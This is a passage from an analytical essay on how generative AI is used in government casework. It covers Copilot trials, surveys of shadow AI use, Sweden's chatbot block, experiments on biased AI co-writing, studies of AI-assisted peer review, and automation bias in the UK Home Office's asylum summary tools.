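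A licence lets someone use Copilot, but it doesn't show whether they do. In one trial, HMRC allocated 3,000 licences at random across different roles, so that enthusiasts could not simply volunteer. Participants saved about 60 minutes a week, according to Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, an estimate HMRC had adjusted for uneven use and for bias in who answered the survey. The 2024 trial's 26 minutes a day comes to 130 minutes over a five-day week, more than twice as much. The two groups had different jobs, so the adjustment may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is still a reason to be cautious about keen users' self-reports.

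Trials like the one in 2024 reveal little about AI's role in decisions. In DWP's part of that trial, staff saved 19 minutes a day and Copilot "was not used to make decisions", according to Civil Service World's *Copilot trial*. Staff could still have used Copilot to summarise the files behind their decisions, and ministers' assurances that a person decides don't rule this out either.

### New Zealand's ministerial letters

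New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) worked with researchers from Victoria University of Wellington to test the use of Copilot for drafting ministers' replies to letters. The researchers began by interviewing staff and learned that officials already used Copilot widely for these replies, in ways that varied a great deal between teams. *Assessing the use of CoPilot to enhance Ministerial processes*, by Templer and Jackson, reports that it was unclear what to tell ministers or the public about this use of Copilot.

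The project team tried three ways of instructing Copilot on 30 cases and chose the best. Seven people then used it to draft replies to simple, moderate and difficult letters. Four had supporting material, such as earlier replies and policy documents, and three had none. Experts and managers marked each draft out of 30 for qualities such as accuracy, tone and completeness.

Supporting material made the biggest difference to simple letters, which scored an average of 28 with it and 18 without. Moderate letters averaged 27 and 24, and difficult ones 24 and 23. All the simple and moderate drafts from the group with material were ready for sign-off. Drafting was between four and ten times faster, though Templer and Jackson call this estimate anecdotal. Seven people are too few to separate the effect of the material from the skill of those who received it, and the published results include no scores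 for letters written without Copilot.

The interviews also suggested that Copilot was good at writing in a sympathetic tone but "less good at saying “no”", which would matter in a refusal letter. Most ministerial letters don't contain a decision about the recipient. But the letters MBIE classed as difficult included complaints about its operations and letters that might require new policy, so some replies could come close to a consequential decision.

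MBIE is now extending the method to more ministers' letters, and it planned to start testing AI agents for the whole process in November 2026. The project also recommended that correspondence staff draft replies with Copilot and subject experts sign them off. Until now, experts have often written the first draft. If the ministry adopts this arrangement everywhere, AI will supply the starting text for most of its replies, but a survey measuring only whether staff use AI would show little of the change.

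### Why a count of users is not a count of decisions

Gallup would count Mrs Pell's caseworker once whether she used AI to summarise the appeal file, to summarise forty files, or only to plan a team lunch. The surveys count people and the rollout figures count licences, but an institution that wants to know how far AI has entered its decisions needs to count the cases in which it was used.

Respondents may also disagree about what a question means. A New Zealand union, the Public Service Association, surveyed 900 members, and 94% said their use of AI was self-initiated, according to the NZ Herald. The alternative was use that a work process required, so an official who chose to open an approved Copilot would also count as self-initiated, and the 94% is therefore not a rate of shadow AI. In the same survey, 58% said nobody had told them what information they must not upload to public AI tools,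 which is better evidence of a problem.

Survey figures also depend on what counts as AI. Oliver Giesecke of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, surveyed American public employees about generative AI specifically. One in four used it for work, and one in six used it at least weekly. Both figures are lower than Gallup's for AI of any kind, though the timing of the surveys may account for some of the difference. Anton Dahbura, an AI expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks Gallup's figures are probably too low. In the radio station WCBM's *AI use on the job rising, but fast adoption faces speed bumps*, he says AI is now so common in business software that workers may not realise they are using it.

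Fear of admitting to unapproved use could make the error larger. An official who pasted a claimant's medical history into a personal ChatGPT account may have broken privacy law, and may not believe an employer's promise that a survey is anonymous. Butler cites a National Cybersecurity Alliance survey in which 43% of AI users, across all sectors, said they had shared sensitive information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge, but no survey can measure how many others did so and didn't admit it.

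Let s be the share of officials who say they use unapproved tools, p the true share, and a the share of actual users who admit it. If nobody falsely claims to use them, s = p × a, so p = s ÷ a. Suppose 270 of the 1,000 officials at a hypothetical agency say they use unapproved tools, the same rate as in the Thomson Reuters survey. If every user admitted it, the agency has 270 users. If three in four did, it has 360, and if only half did, it has 540.

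Some officials may wrongly say yes because they don't know that the agency has approved the tool they use. Correcting for these mistakes would lower the estimate. If f is the share of the officials who don't use unapproved tools but wrongly say yes, the formula becomes p = (s − f) ÷ (a − f). If all the real users answer honestly and one in ten of the others mistakenly says yes, the agency has about 190 users of unapproved tools.

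The agency still does not know how many of its shadow users rely on these tools for consequential decisions. If there are 270 shadow users and one in ten does so, that is 27 officials. If there are 540 and half do so, it is 270 officials. Both estimates are compatible with the same survey result. Uncertainty about the number of users accounts for a twofold difference between them, and uncertainty about what those users do with the tools accounts for a fivefold difference. An agency that could add only one question to its survey would probably learn more by asking whether staff had used AI on a case in the past week than by trying to get more honest answers about which tool they used.

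Survey researchers can encourage honesty with a method called randomised response. Each official tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so a yes doesn't reveal any individual's true answer. Among 1,000 officials, about 500 will say yes because of the coin. If 680 say yes in total, the other 180 come from the 500 or so who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 36%. The coin adds random error, so the method needs a large group, and it works only if officials trust it enough to follow the instructions. Audit logs and estimates based on the wording of documents avoid asking staff, but they also have gaps.

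### Whether approved tools or blocks reduce shadow AI

On 26 October 2026 Sweden's Government Offices, made up of the prime minister's office and the ministries, stopped staff from using the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude on work computers. Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here's why* (2026) attributes the ban to concerns about data security. Anyone who tries to open either chatbot is now redirected to Copilot, according to Il Post's *Il governo svedese ha bloccato l'accesso ad alcuni servizi di intelligenza artificiale* (2026). The government said some employees had been sharing information with AI services that had no agreement with it to protect that information. It had approved Copilot after a risk assessment and extra security measures.

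Despite the block, Dolejš reports in *Švédská vláda blokuje ChatGPT a Claude na služebních počítačích* that staff can still reach ChatGPT and Claude through an internal platform called Intric. Only a limited number of them will have this access, according to *Небезпечний ШІ* (2026) in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес. Because Sweden has combined a block, an approved alternative and a supervised route to the blocked models, it will be hard to tell which was responsible if shadow AI use falls.

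There are good reasons to expect unapproved use to fall somewhat. Officials who used ChatGPT only because it was easy to reach will probably accept Copilot, which is now just as easy to reach. The block also makes clear that the government does not approve of the browser versions. But, like the block in Victoria, it does not cover personal phones. The number of tools is another difficulty. An internal check at Sweden's transport agency found staff entering sensitive information into ten different AI tools, according to Dolejš. The Government Offices had already restricted the Chinese model DeepSeek, but if ministry staff use as many tools as the agency's staff, several may still be available to them.

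Butler argues that outright bans tend to hide shadow AI rather than end it, and that technical controls may do the same unless staff also get approved tools that meet their needs. This is plausible, but the article contains no measurements to support it. The quality of the approved tool probably matters a good deal. In the 2024 British trial, most organisations kept Copilot from searching the internet, so it relied on their own data. An official who wanted to check recent news about a country or company would still have had a reason to use another tool.

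Approved tools may also increase the total amount of AI assistance. Makridis reports that in public bodies that have adopted AI, 65% of employees whose managers actively support it use it frequently, compared with 37% where support is low. The gap does not prove that encouragement causes use, because managers may be more supportive where AI is more useful. Suppose 30 officials in an office of 100 use their own chatbots, and the office then buys Copilot and blocks other AI tools. A year later, 60 officials use Copilot and 15 still use a chatbot on their phones. The number of shadow users has halved, but the number of officials with AI help has at least doubled. This mostly makes tracing easier, because much more of the help now passes through a system the institution controls, although the remaining 15 shadow users are harder to find than before.

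Policies can also change before anyone measures their effects. DWP had banned staff from using ChatGPT by February 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and it joined the Copilot trial that autumn. Surveys of unapproved use before the ban, after it, and after Copilot arrived would have helped to separate the effect of banning ChatGPT from the effect of offering Copilot.

Researchers could still do something similar in Sweden. Press accounts of the Swedish block give no figures for use before or after it, and visits to ChatGPT from work computers will now fall to almost nothing whatever staff do on their phones. But while the tax agency and the agency that runs compulsory care institutions have already blocked both chatbots, the Enforcement Authority, which collects debts, was still considering a block in October. If it has not yet imposed one, researchers could survey its staff anonymously about all their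 AI use, including on personal devices, and repeat the survey several months after a block. Asking staff at an agency with no block the same questions on the same dates would show how much of any change would have happened anyway.

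## Whether a draft or summary changes what people decide

Two summaries of Mrs Pell's file could both pass a fact check and still suggest different decisions. One begins with the missed assessment, explains the rule and mentions near the end that she rang the day before. The other begins with the hospital stay and the phone call. A senior officer who reads the first will probably look for a reason to excuse Mrs Pell, while one who reads the second will probably look for a reason to refuse her.

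A first draft can have a similar effect on the person who edits it. Someone who starts from a draft mostly has to decide whether it is good enough, rather than work out what matters about the case. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has said that he often uses a chatbot for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts. According to AlgorithmWatch, he gives it loose ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, and usually repeats this four or five times. He can reject anything he doesn't like, but by then he is choosing among headings and ideas the chatbot produced.

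A summary can affect a decision more than a draft can, because someone who reads only the summary can't judge what it left out, whereas an editor can notice that a draft is missing something she knows.

Writing out a suggested view may also lead people to adopt it. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) point to research on self-persuasion, in which people are swayed more by arguments they develop themselves than by other people's. Suppose Mrs Pell's caseworker accepts a suggested sentence saying that the claimant gave inadequate notice, then adds two sentences of her own in support. Having argued for a refusal herself, she may now believe in it more.

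### The co-writing experiments

The best evidence for self-persuasion with AI comes from experiments in which software suggests text as people type. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, based on GPT-3, now a very old model, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it argue in favour of social media for one group and against it for the other. Participants could press a key to accept a suggestion, or ignore it and keep typing.

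People who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The researchers then surveyed everyone about their own opinions, and 35% of the unaided writers said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant.

The researchers also report effect sizes, which divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. The effect on opinions in the survey was about 0.2 in each direction. With an effect that size, a random person from the assisted group would be closer to the assistant's view than a random unaided writer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect on the writing itself was larger, at about 0.5.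 Participants took the survey in the same session as the writing, so it doesn't show whether their new opinions lasted.

Haste explains part of the effect on the writing. People who finished in under 160 seconds shifted furthest towards the assistant's side, but those who took four to six minutes still shifted about half as far. Only 30% of participants who disagreed with the assistant, and 10% of those who agreed with it, said its suggestions were unbalanced. This makes the Home Office's asylum pilot less reassuring, because its evidence on influence came from interviews with users, who may not have noticed any.

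Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues later tested the effect on more serious subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Their two experiments, published in March 2026, had more than 2,500 participants, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale. So did people who accepted none of the suggestions, which means an assistant can influence people even when none of its text ends up in what they write.

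PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that reading similar arguments as plain text changed people's views less than co-writing with AI did. New information alone therefore does not explain the effect of co-writing.

Bhat and colleagues studied how this influence happens by interviewing 19 people while replaying each person's writing session, and by analysing logs from 1,291 sessions on the platform that Jakesch and colleagues had built. Writers tended to stop asking what they thought about the topic and ask instead whether they agreed with the latest suggestion. One participant, who had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, accepted points about fake news, mental health and harassment because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Even when people rejected a suggestion, they sometimes wrote a reply to it, so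 the suggestion still determined what they wrote about.

In the logs, people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had roughly four times the odds of covering that topic in their essay. Their odds of covering it in words they typed themselves were still 65% higher. These figures probably exaggerate the assistant's influence, since it continued each person's text and would often suggest topics the person had already raised. But the platform assigned people to the favourable or critical assistant at random, and the two groups wrote about clearly different topics.

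Other experiments have found less influence. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) reports mixed results on whether gender bias passes from an assistant to a writer. In one study it cites, by Baumler and Daumé III, people's stories stayed stereotypical even when the model suggested words that went against the stereotype. But those suggestions were single words, and *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier work in which paragraph-length suggestions affected opinions more. Office assistants usually supply whole paragraphs or pages, so experiments with single words may understate their influence.

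### Whether warnings help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote. Neither warning reduced the shift, as Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

A warning did work in a different setting. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception they held. When participants first read a short message claiming that the chatbot was biased against their political party, the conversation changed their minds 28% less, though most of the effect remained. These participants also had an obvious reason for distrust and could see that the chatbot was arguing with them, whereas someone who accepts an assistant's ending to a sentence may not feel that anyone is arguing with them.

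Office software typically warns only that AI can make mistakes. This gives Mrs Pell's caseworker a reason to check facts but doesn't indicate how a draft might be biased. A warning that the tool tends to understate claimants' reasons for missing appointments would be far more useful, but her agency could give one only after measuring the tool's output.

As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before turning to AI. This should at least keep the AI from shaping his initial view, though it may still influence his conclusion. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people first judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of a biased AI. They changed their own answer in about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed, and almost never where it agreed, so forming an opinion first did not make them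 immune to its influence. However, judging ambiguous faces is very different from deciding a benefit appeal, and it is often sensible to reconsider when someone disagrees.

### Slant in summaries and edits

Researchers know more about slant in AI summaries than about how it affects readers. Rickman found that one of two models played down women's needs in summaries of care records. A council that allocates care by need might give a woman less support after reading such a summary. But Rickman compared the summaries with each other and did not test what social workers would do with them.

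AlgorithmWatch found a slant that is harder to spot. In one of its small tests, a model rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to a university economics institute, but at 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to a foundation that normally opposes nuclear power. The score was lower because the model treated the second attribution as implausible. A person might reasonably give an argument more weight if it had convinced an opponent. An official who asked for the strongest points from a public consultation might never learn that the named source had affected the selection.

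Editing can change meaning too. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. They gave the first drafts and comments to three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all now superseded, and compared the results with the students' revisions. They measured changes in meaning with software that maps texts as points in a mathematical space, placing those with similar content close together. The students' revisions moved the essays a short way in various directions, while the models' edits moved them much further and mostly in the same direction.

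This happened even when models were told to fix only the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, and that "perhaps" America was not ready. A model's grammar edit reversed the first claim, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed the "perhaps". A signatory might well catch such a reversal in a decision letter, but a missing "perhaps" is easier to overlook. In Mrs Pell's case, a word like that could be the difference between an uncertain finding and a firm one.

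Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them an AI assistant, and about half of the 55 let it write a large part of the essay. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among these heavy users than among people without AI. The assistant may not explain the whole difference, because the heavy users chose to rely on it and may have had weaker opinions from the start. Participants who used it only lightly, such as for information or advice, wrote essays much like those of people without it. If officials behave the same way, an institution would learn more from how they used a tool than from the fact that they used it.

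### Evidence from peer review

Some academic conferences publish their reviews, scores and final decisions, so researchers can look for effects on real outcomes. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, publishes them even for papers it rejects. Several reviewers score each paper, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs their reviews and recommends a decision. The area chair is a little like the senior officer in Mrs Pell's appeal, who relies on someone else's summary and recommendation.

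In *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues studied all 28,028 reviews for the 2024 conference. Nobody had recorded which reviewers used AI, so the researchers inferred it from the wording with GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector. They estimated that at least 15.8% of the reviews had AI assistance. Among reviews of the same paper, scores were on average 0.14 points higher in the AI-assisted ones, on a scale from 1 to 10.

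To see whether this affected decisions, they matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a paper on a similar subject that had none and whose other reviewers gave identical scores. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted 8 could be matched with one that had human scores of 5, 6 and 7. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers the difference was 4.9 points, or about one extra acceptance for every twenty papers.

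That is more than double the rate in the earlier example of a summariser that changes one close case in fifty. It also favours applicants, so influence need not mean more refusals. Latona and colleagues did not measure the quality of the reviews, so some of the extra acceptances may have been good decisions.

A more serious weakness of the study is that generous or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use AI, and they might have given higher scores anyway. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out the possibility that AI users reviewed better papers, but it doesn't rule out this one. The detector could also bias the result if it tended to mistake bland, friendly reviews for AI writing.

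This sort of self-selection can have a large effect. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) analysed 74,414 pairs of papers and reviews from the 2024 and 2025 conferences, and classed 22.5% of the reviews as AI-aided. Papers that appeared to be AI-aided scored almost a point lower than others. People writing weaker papers probably used AI more, since help with the writing seems unlikely to lower scores that much.

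Later work mostly agrees with Latona and colleagues that AI use is associated with higher scores. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) linked AI use to both higher and lower scores, though more often to higher ones. It also found that reviewers used AI mainly to summarise papers or improve clarity, and concluded that careful use of this kind has a relatively minor effect.

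Abdulhai and colleagues looked at about 9,000 papers from the 2026 conference that each had one review classed as fully human and one classed as fully AI-written. The average score was 4.43 in the AI reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. The 0.3-point gap is much smaller than the "full point" in the study's abstract. Reproducibility came up more than twice as often in the AI reviews as in the human ones, while clarity and relevance came up less often. The reviewers were specialists whose names senior colleagues could see, and the conference did not allow them to generate reviews with AI.

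A higher score matters to an author only if it changes the decision. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* that when an experiment changes only a paper's presentation, a different score does not by itself show a different decision. Latona and colleagues, unusually, traced the effect through to acceptance, but their result still needs a test that does not depend on a detector.

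### From reviewers to officials

There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect on officials than on participants in the co-writing experiments. Jakesch and colleagues built their assistant to argue for one side, and 86% of the full sentences it suggested did so. They also chose a topic on which people's views were not too entrenched. Nobody has instructed Copilot to favour refusing benefits, and training, rules and the prospect of an appeal constrain officials' decisions.

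Rules protect some parts of a decision better than others. Mrs Pell was required to tell the agency beforehand that she would miss her appointment, and the call log can show whether she did. A slanted summary will not change the answer if the officer sees the log, although an omission could. She also needed a good reason for missing the appointment. Being in hospital is an easy case, but a sick child or a cancelled bus would leave the officer room to decide either way, and the tone of a summary might then affect the decision. Decisions about whether an asylum seeker is credible or a prisoner is ready for parole leave even more room for judgement.

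Some features of official work could make the effect stronger. The fastest writers in the 2023 experiment were the most affected, and caseworkers often have long queues, which may make them write quickly. Officials may also see the same tool's summaries all day, whereas the participants used an assistant for a few minutes. In research that *Contaminated Collaboration* cites, politically biased models changed how people allocated resources as well as their opinions.

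AI drafts and summaries probably change the decision in few clear cases and some close ones. The number is unknown because none of these studies measured decisions by officials, and the Home Office pilot did not measure influence.

### What a direct trial would measure

A trial could start with closed cases to avoid putting claimants at risk. Researchers would randomly assign officials to decide the cases from the file alone, from the file and a human summary, or from the file and an AI summary. The human summary is needed because any summary might change decisions, not only one written by AI. To test framing separately, some officials could receive one of two accurate AI summaries that differ only in the order of the facts.

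The trial would mainly record each official's decision. Software could also log which pages they opened. If officials with an AI summary rarely opened page 61, the trial would show both whether and how the summary had affected their decisions.

Comparing approval rates could miss changes that cancel out. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the summaries turn ten refusals into approvals and ten approvals into refusals. The approval rate stays the same, but twenty people get a different decision. To detect this, several officials need to decide the same file with the summary, and several others without it. If 16 of 20 officials allow Mrs Pell's appeal from the file alone, and only 6 of 20 do so with the AI summary, then the summary very probably affects decisions in her case, even if the overall approval rate doesn't change.

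A trial needs many cases to detect a small effect. If p is the approval rate and δ is the change researchers want to detect, a common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ δ² cases for an 80% chance of detecting it. For close cases with a 50% approval rate, detecting a change of one case in fifty takes about 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02², or 10,000 cases per group. Detecting a change of one in twenty takes about 1,600. Both numbers rise if each official decides many cases, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

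Having each official switch between AI-assisted and unaided work would require fewer officials but might hide part of the effect. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes an experiment to test whether people who have worked with a biased system repeat its errors when they work alone. If officials do, the AI will also have influenced their later unaided decisions, so comparing the two could understate its effect.

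A panel that had not seen the AI text would then have to judge which decisions were better. An AI summary might improve a decision by drawing attention to a phone call that a tired caseworker would have missed, and a trial that counted every changed decision as harm would record that improvement as harm.

Officials who know they are in a test may take more care than usual, so a trial on live work would be more convincing. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes such a trial in peer review. ICLR ran a randomised experiment in which an AI system gave optional feedback on 20,000 reviews, and 27% of reviewers revised what they had written. A government department could allocate Copilot licences to caseworkers at random, as HMRC did in its time-saving trial, and compare the decisions of those with and without one.

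## Whether human reviewers catch errors in AI drafts and summaries

If an AI summary leaves out Mrs Pell's phone call, the omission does her no harm if the senior officer finds the call in the file. Automation bias makes the officer less likely to find it, and leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, someone acts on false information from a tool. For example, the officer reads in the summary that Mrs Pell never rang and signs a letter that repeats it. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the tool didn't prompt them, as when the officer never opens the call log because the summary doesn't mention a call.

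An officer can catch a false statement by checking each sentence of the summary against the file. To catch an omission, she has to read the whole file and compare it with the summary. She could confirm every sentence of a two-page summary and still miss a relevant fact that it omits from page 61 of the file.

### Why people stop checking

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it among doctors using software that gives clinical advice, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey explained it as a problem of attention. People have limited attention, and they tend to check less carefully when a machine offers an answer. According to Okumura's (2026) summary of their analysis in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, people skip checking most when they are under heavy mental load.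 *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* also lists complex tasks, short deadlines and trust in the system as causes. It concludes that safeguards can reduce automation bias but cannot reliably remove it.

Even expert reviewers miss some errors. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

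*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and radiologists might trust a real product more or less.

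Because trust reduces checking, a better model may not reduce the number of errors that reach a decision. The share of summaries that get through with a serious error is the error rate multiplied by the share of those errors that reviewers miss. For example, if 9% of an agency's summaries have a serious error and its officers catch 80% of them, 18 bad summaries in every 1,000 get through. If a new model cuts the error rate to 3%, but the officers, who now rarely see a mistake, catch only 40%, the number that get through is still 18.

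### Why prose is harder to check than a score

An official who receives a risk score from a tool like DWP's Advances Model still has to look at the claim and find reasons for a decision. An AI draft already contains reasons, and if they are well written, the official may feel that somebody has already done that work. A draft also gives the official more to check than a score does. A two-page summary might contain forty factual statements, which would take 20 minutes to confirm at 30 seconds each, and any false statements would be worded as confidently as the true ones.

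The radiologists saw only a category, so a tool can mislead people without prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias worse, but none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly. Some evidence suggests that good prose is a poor guide to accuracy. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a small test in which health professionals rated replies that GPT-3.5, an old model, wrote to patients as more readable and more empathetic than doctors' replies, but found no significant difference in accuracy.

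A draft may also lack the hedges that would prompt a check. Okumura gave four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google statistical results that were too weak to show that one thing caused another. At least 92% of each model's responses avoided a causal claim when the request was for academic scrutiny, but at most 18% did when it was for practical advice. Officials mostly ask practical questions, though Okumura's scenarios were about organisations adopting AI, not casework. A short follow-up asking the models to reconsider restored most of the caution. A caseworker could do the same in a few seconds, but she would first have to suspect that the draft was too confident.

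### Experiments on reviewing drafts

Doctors who answer patients' messages do a job similar to that of officials who sign letters. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 on AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, doctors made little use of the drafts, and almost all the drafts needed editing before sending. The drafts were usually longer than doctors' own replies. Many doctors felt the tool lightened their work, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

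It is mildly encouraging that doctors edit nearly everything, because it means they are not simply approving the drafts. But a doctor could shorten a reply and make its tone warmer while missing a wrong dose, so counting edits doesn't show how many errors reviewers catch. To measure that, researchers have to know where the errors are, usually because they inserted them.

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to edit an abstract, the short summary at the start of a scientific paper, until it was fit to submit to an imaginary conference. Some received an abstract written by a person and others one written by an AI, and only some in each group were told which they had. Other experts then accepted or rejected the edited abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written the originals. Payments gave both the editors and these experts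 a reason to do the job well.

Participants who did not know the source edited the AI abstracts less than the human ones, often because they found the AI ones more readable. When participants knew the source, they edited both about equally, mostly because they edited the human abstracts less. Labelling had only a minor effect on the editing of AI abstracts, so printing "AI-generated" at the top of Mrs Pell's summary is unlikely to bring much extra scrutiny.

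The lighter editing may have been reasonable, since the reviewers accepted AI and human abstracts at similar rates. But those reviewers judged whether an abstract was good enough to publish. A summary of Mrs Pell's file could meet that standard and still omit her phone call.

The most encouraging experiment concerns default judgments, in which a court rules for one side because the other did not respond. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles on debt collection cases. Only 6% of defendants there respond, so court staff are often the only people who might notice a flaw in the creditor's papers. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. The case files the researchers collected averaged about 55 pages.

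The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, defects should have prevented the judgment. Another 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% needed corrections before judgment was granted. Human review without AI can evidently miss many errors. The court sends up to 30,000 requests for judgment to its staff each year, so 4% could mean that up to 1,200 people a year lose cases the court should have thrown out.

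The researchers then built an assistant that checks a case against seven requirements and recommends an answer on each. It links every recommendation to quotations or tables in the filings, and flags any requirement for which it finds too little evidence. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement than those without it, and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest on the requirements where students had to search the most pages, with errors falling by as much as 62%.

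A reader can find the answer to each requirement in the documents, such as whether the creditor sued within four years of the last payment, but officials often have to make looser judgements. The average gain could also hide cases where a wrong recommendation misled a student who would have been right alone. Worledge and colleagues regard this as the most damaging form of automation bias. Even so, the trial shows that AI can make human review better as well as faster, at least when the tool leads the reader back to the documents.

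### The asylum tools in Britain

The Home Office's two asylum tools, the interview summariser and Asylum Policy Search, work differently from the Los Angeles assistant. Asylum Policy Search draws on the department's notes on conditions in each country, which caseworkers use to judge whether a person would be in danger if returned. The Home Office says caseworkers must still open the full note.

In the summariser's pilot, specialists removed the summaries from 9% of cases, which then went ahead without AI. This protected the claimants, but it meant that the pilot never tested whether caseworkers would notice a bad summary. The finding that the tool did not affect decision quality applies to summaries that somebody had already checked. After the pilot, 23% of users surveyed said they were not fully confident in the summaries. The survey had 26 responses, so this was probably six people.

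Caseworkers with a summary also reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%, which implies about 72 minutes for the comparison group and 49 for the pilot group. Illingworth argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript, but ministers say that caseworkers still read everything. Caseworkers return to the transcript when they write the decision, and the Home Office designed the summary partly to refresh their memory. Both statements could therefore be true if caseworkers read the full transcript once and used the summary the second time. A log of which pages they opened would show whether they did.

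Asylum Policy Search saved an estimated 37 minutes per case in the pilot. Users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries, but only 54% of survey respondents said they would continue to use it.

Norris, then the responsible minister, said the summariser became operational on 27 April 2026. Specialists now check only a sample. Of the 203 summaries in their sample, 45 (22%) failed and 139 passed. The specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 failed again, or 15% of the sample. Nearly half of the summaries in the second review did not fail, so even specialists may disagree about what counts as a bad summary.

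These numbers come from the Home Office's replies to freedom of information requests. Open Rights Group compared them with the pilot and called the new rates significantly higher than 9%. It is unclear whether the two tests are the same, because the pilot removed summaries with missing information, while the later check cannot fail a summary for low relevance alone. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the group found the procedure for failing a summary unclear.

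The group's best-known figure, that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries, is also an estimate. It comes from dividing the 203 summaries checked by roughly 70,000, the number of cases the Home Office handles in four months at its average rate. The department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. If the tool produced only 20,000, the specialists checked about 1%.

The group also found that there is "no quality assurance" for the summaries, which fits poorly with its own account of the specialists' checks. It probably means, as Illingworth explained, that the mandatory monthly check covers whether the caseworker read all the evidence but not the AI summary.

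Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Even if there were only 10,000 summaries in that time, a 22% failure rate would mean 2,200 bad ones. Illingworth notes that voluntary reporting always misses a lot. Busy caseworkers may have spotted many bad summaries and gone back to the transcript without reporting them, or they may have missed them, and there is no way to tell which from the inbox.

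The Home Office's replies rest mainly on the caseworker's duty to read all the evidence. Norris told Parliament in April that quality checks cover whether caseworkers considered every document submitted, and that expert testing of Asylum Policy Search was continuing. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to Electronic Immigration Network. In October a spokesperson said that the tools "cannot be used in isolation", that the department regularly monitors their performance, and that it will publish new evaluations. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays that statement from the magazine WIRED. It adds that in January OpenAI will retire GPT-4, which WIRED named as the model behind both tools. A new model would need new checks, because the results from the 203 summaries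 would no longer apply to the tool in use.

WIRED also reported that in July a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child. WIRED did not say whether either tool was involved. If the judge was right, any human review of the refusal failed to keep the false document out.

In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Tuckett (2026), the chief inspector of borders and immigration, describes the conditions in which caseworkers do this reviewing. His inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 met the Home Office's quality standard, against a target of 75%. The department's own figure was 62%. In a survey, 84% of caseworkers said that senior managers put quantity before quality. Those who left typically did so after about 11 months, so many caseworkers may lack the experience that gave some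 radiologists partial protection.

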